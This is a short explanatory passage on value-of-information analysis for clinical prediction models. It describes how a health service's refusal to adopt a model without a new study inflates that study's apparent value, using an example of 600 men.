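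If a health service refuses to adopt any model without a new study, the study looks much more valuable. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues point out that analysts should then compare the study's results with current practice instead of with the best choice on present evidence. In the example of the 600 men, this raises the study's maximum value from about 0.00006 to 0.010 per man. Nearly all of that value comes from being allowed to use a model that was already the better choice.
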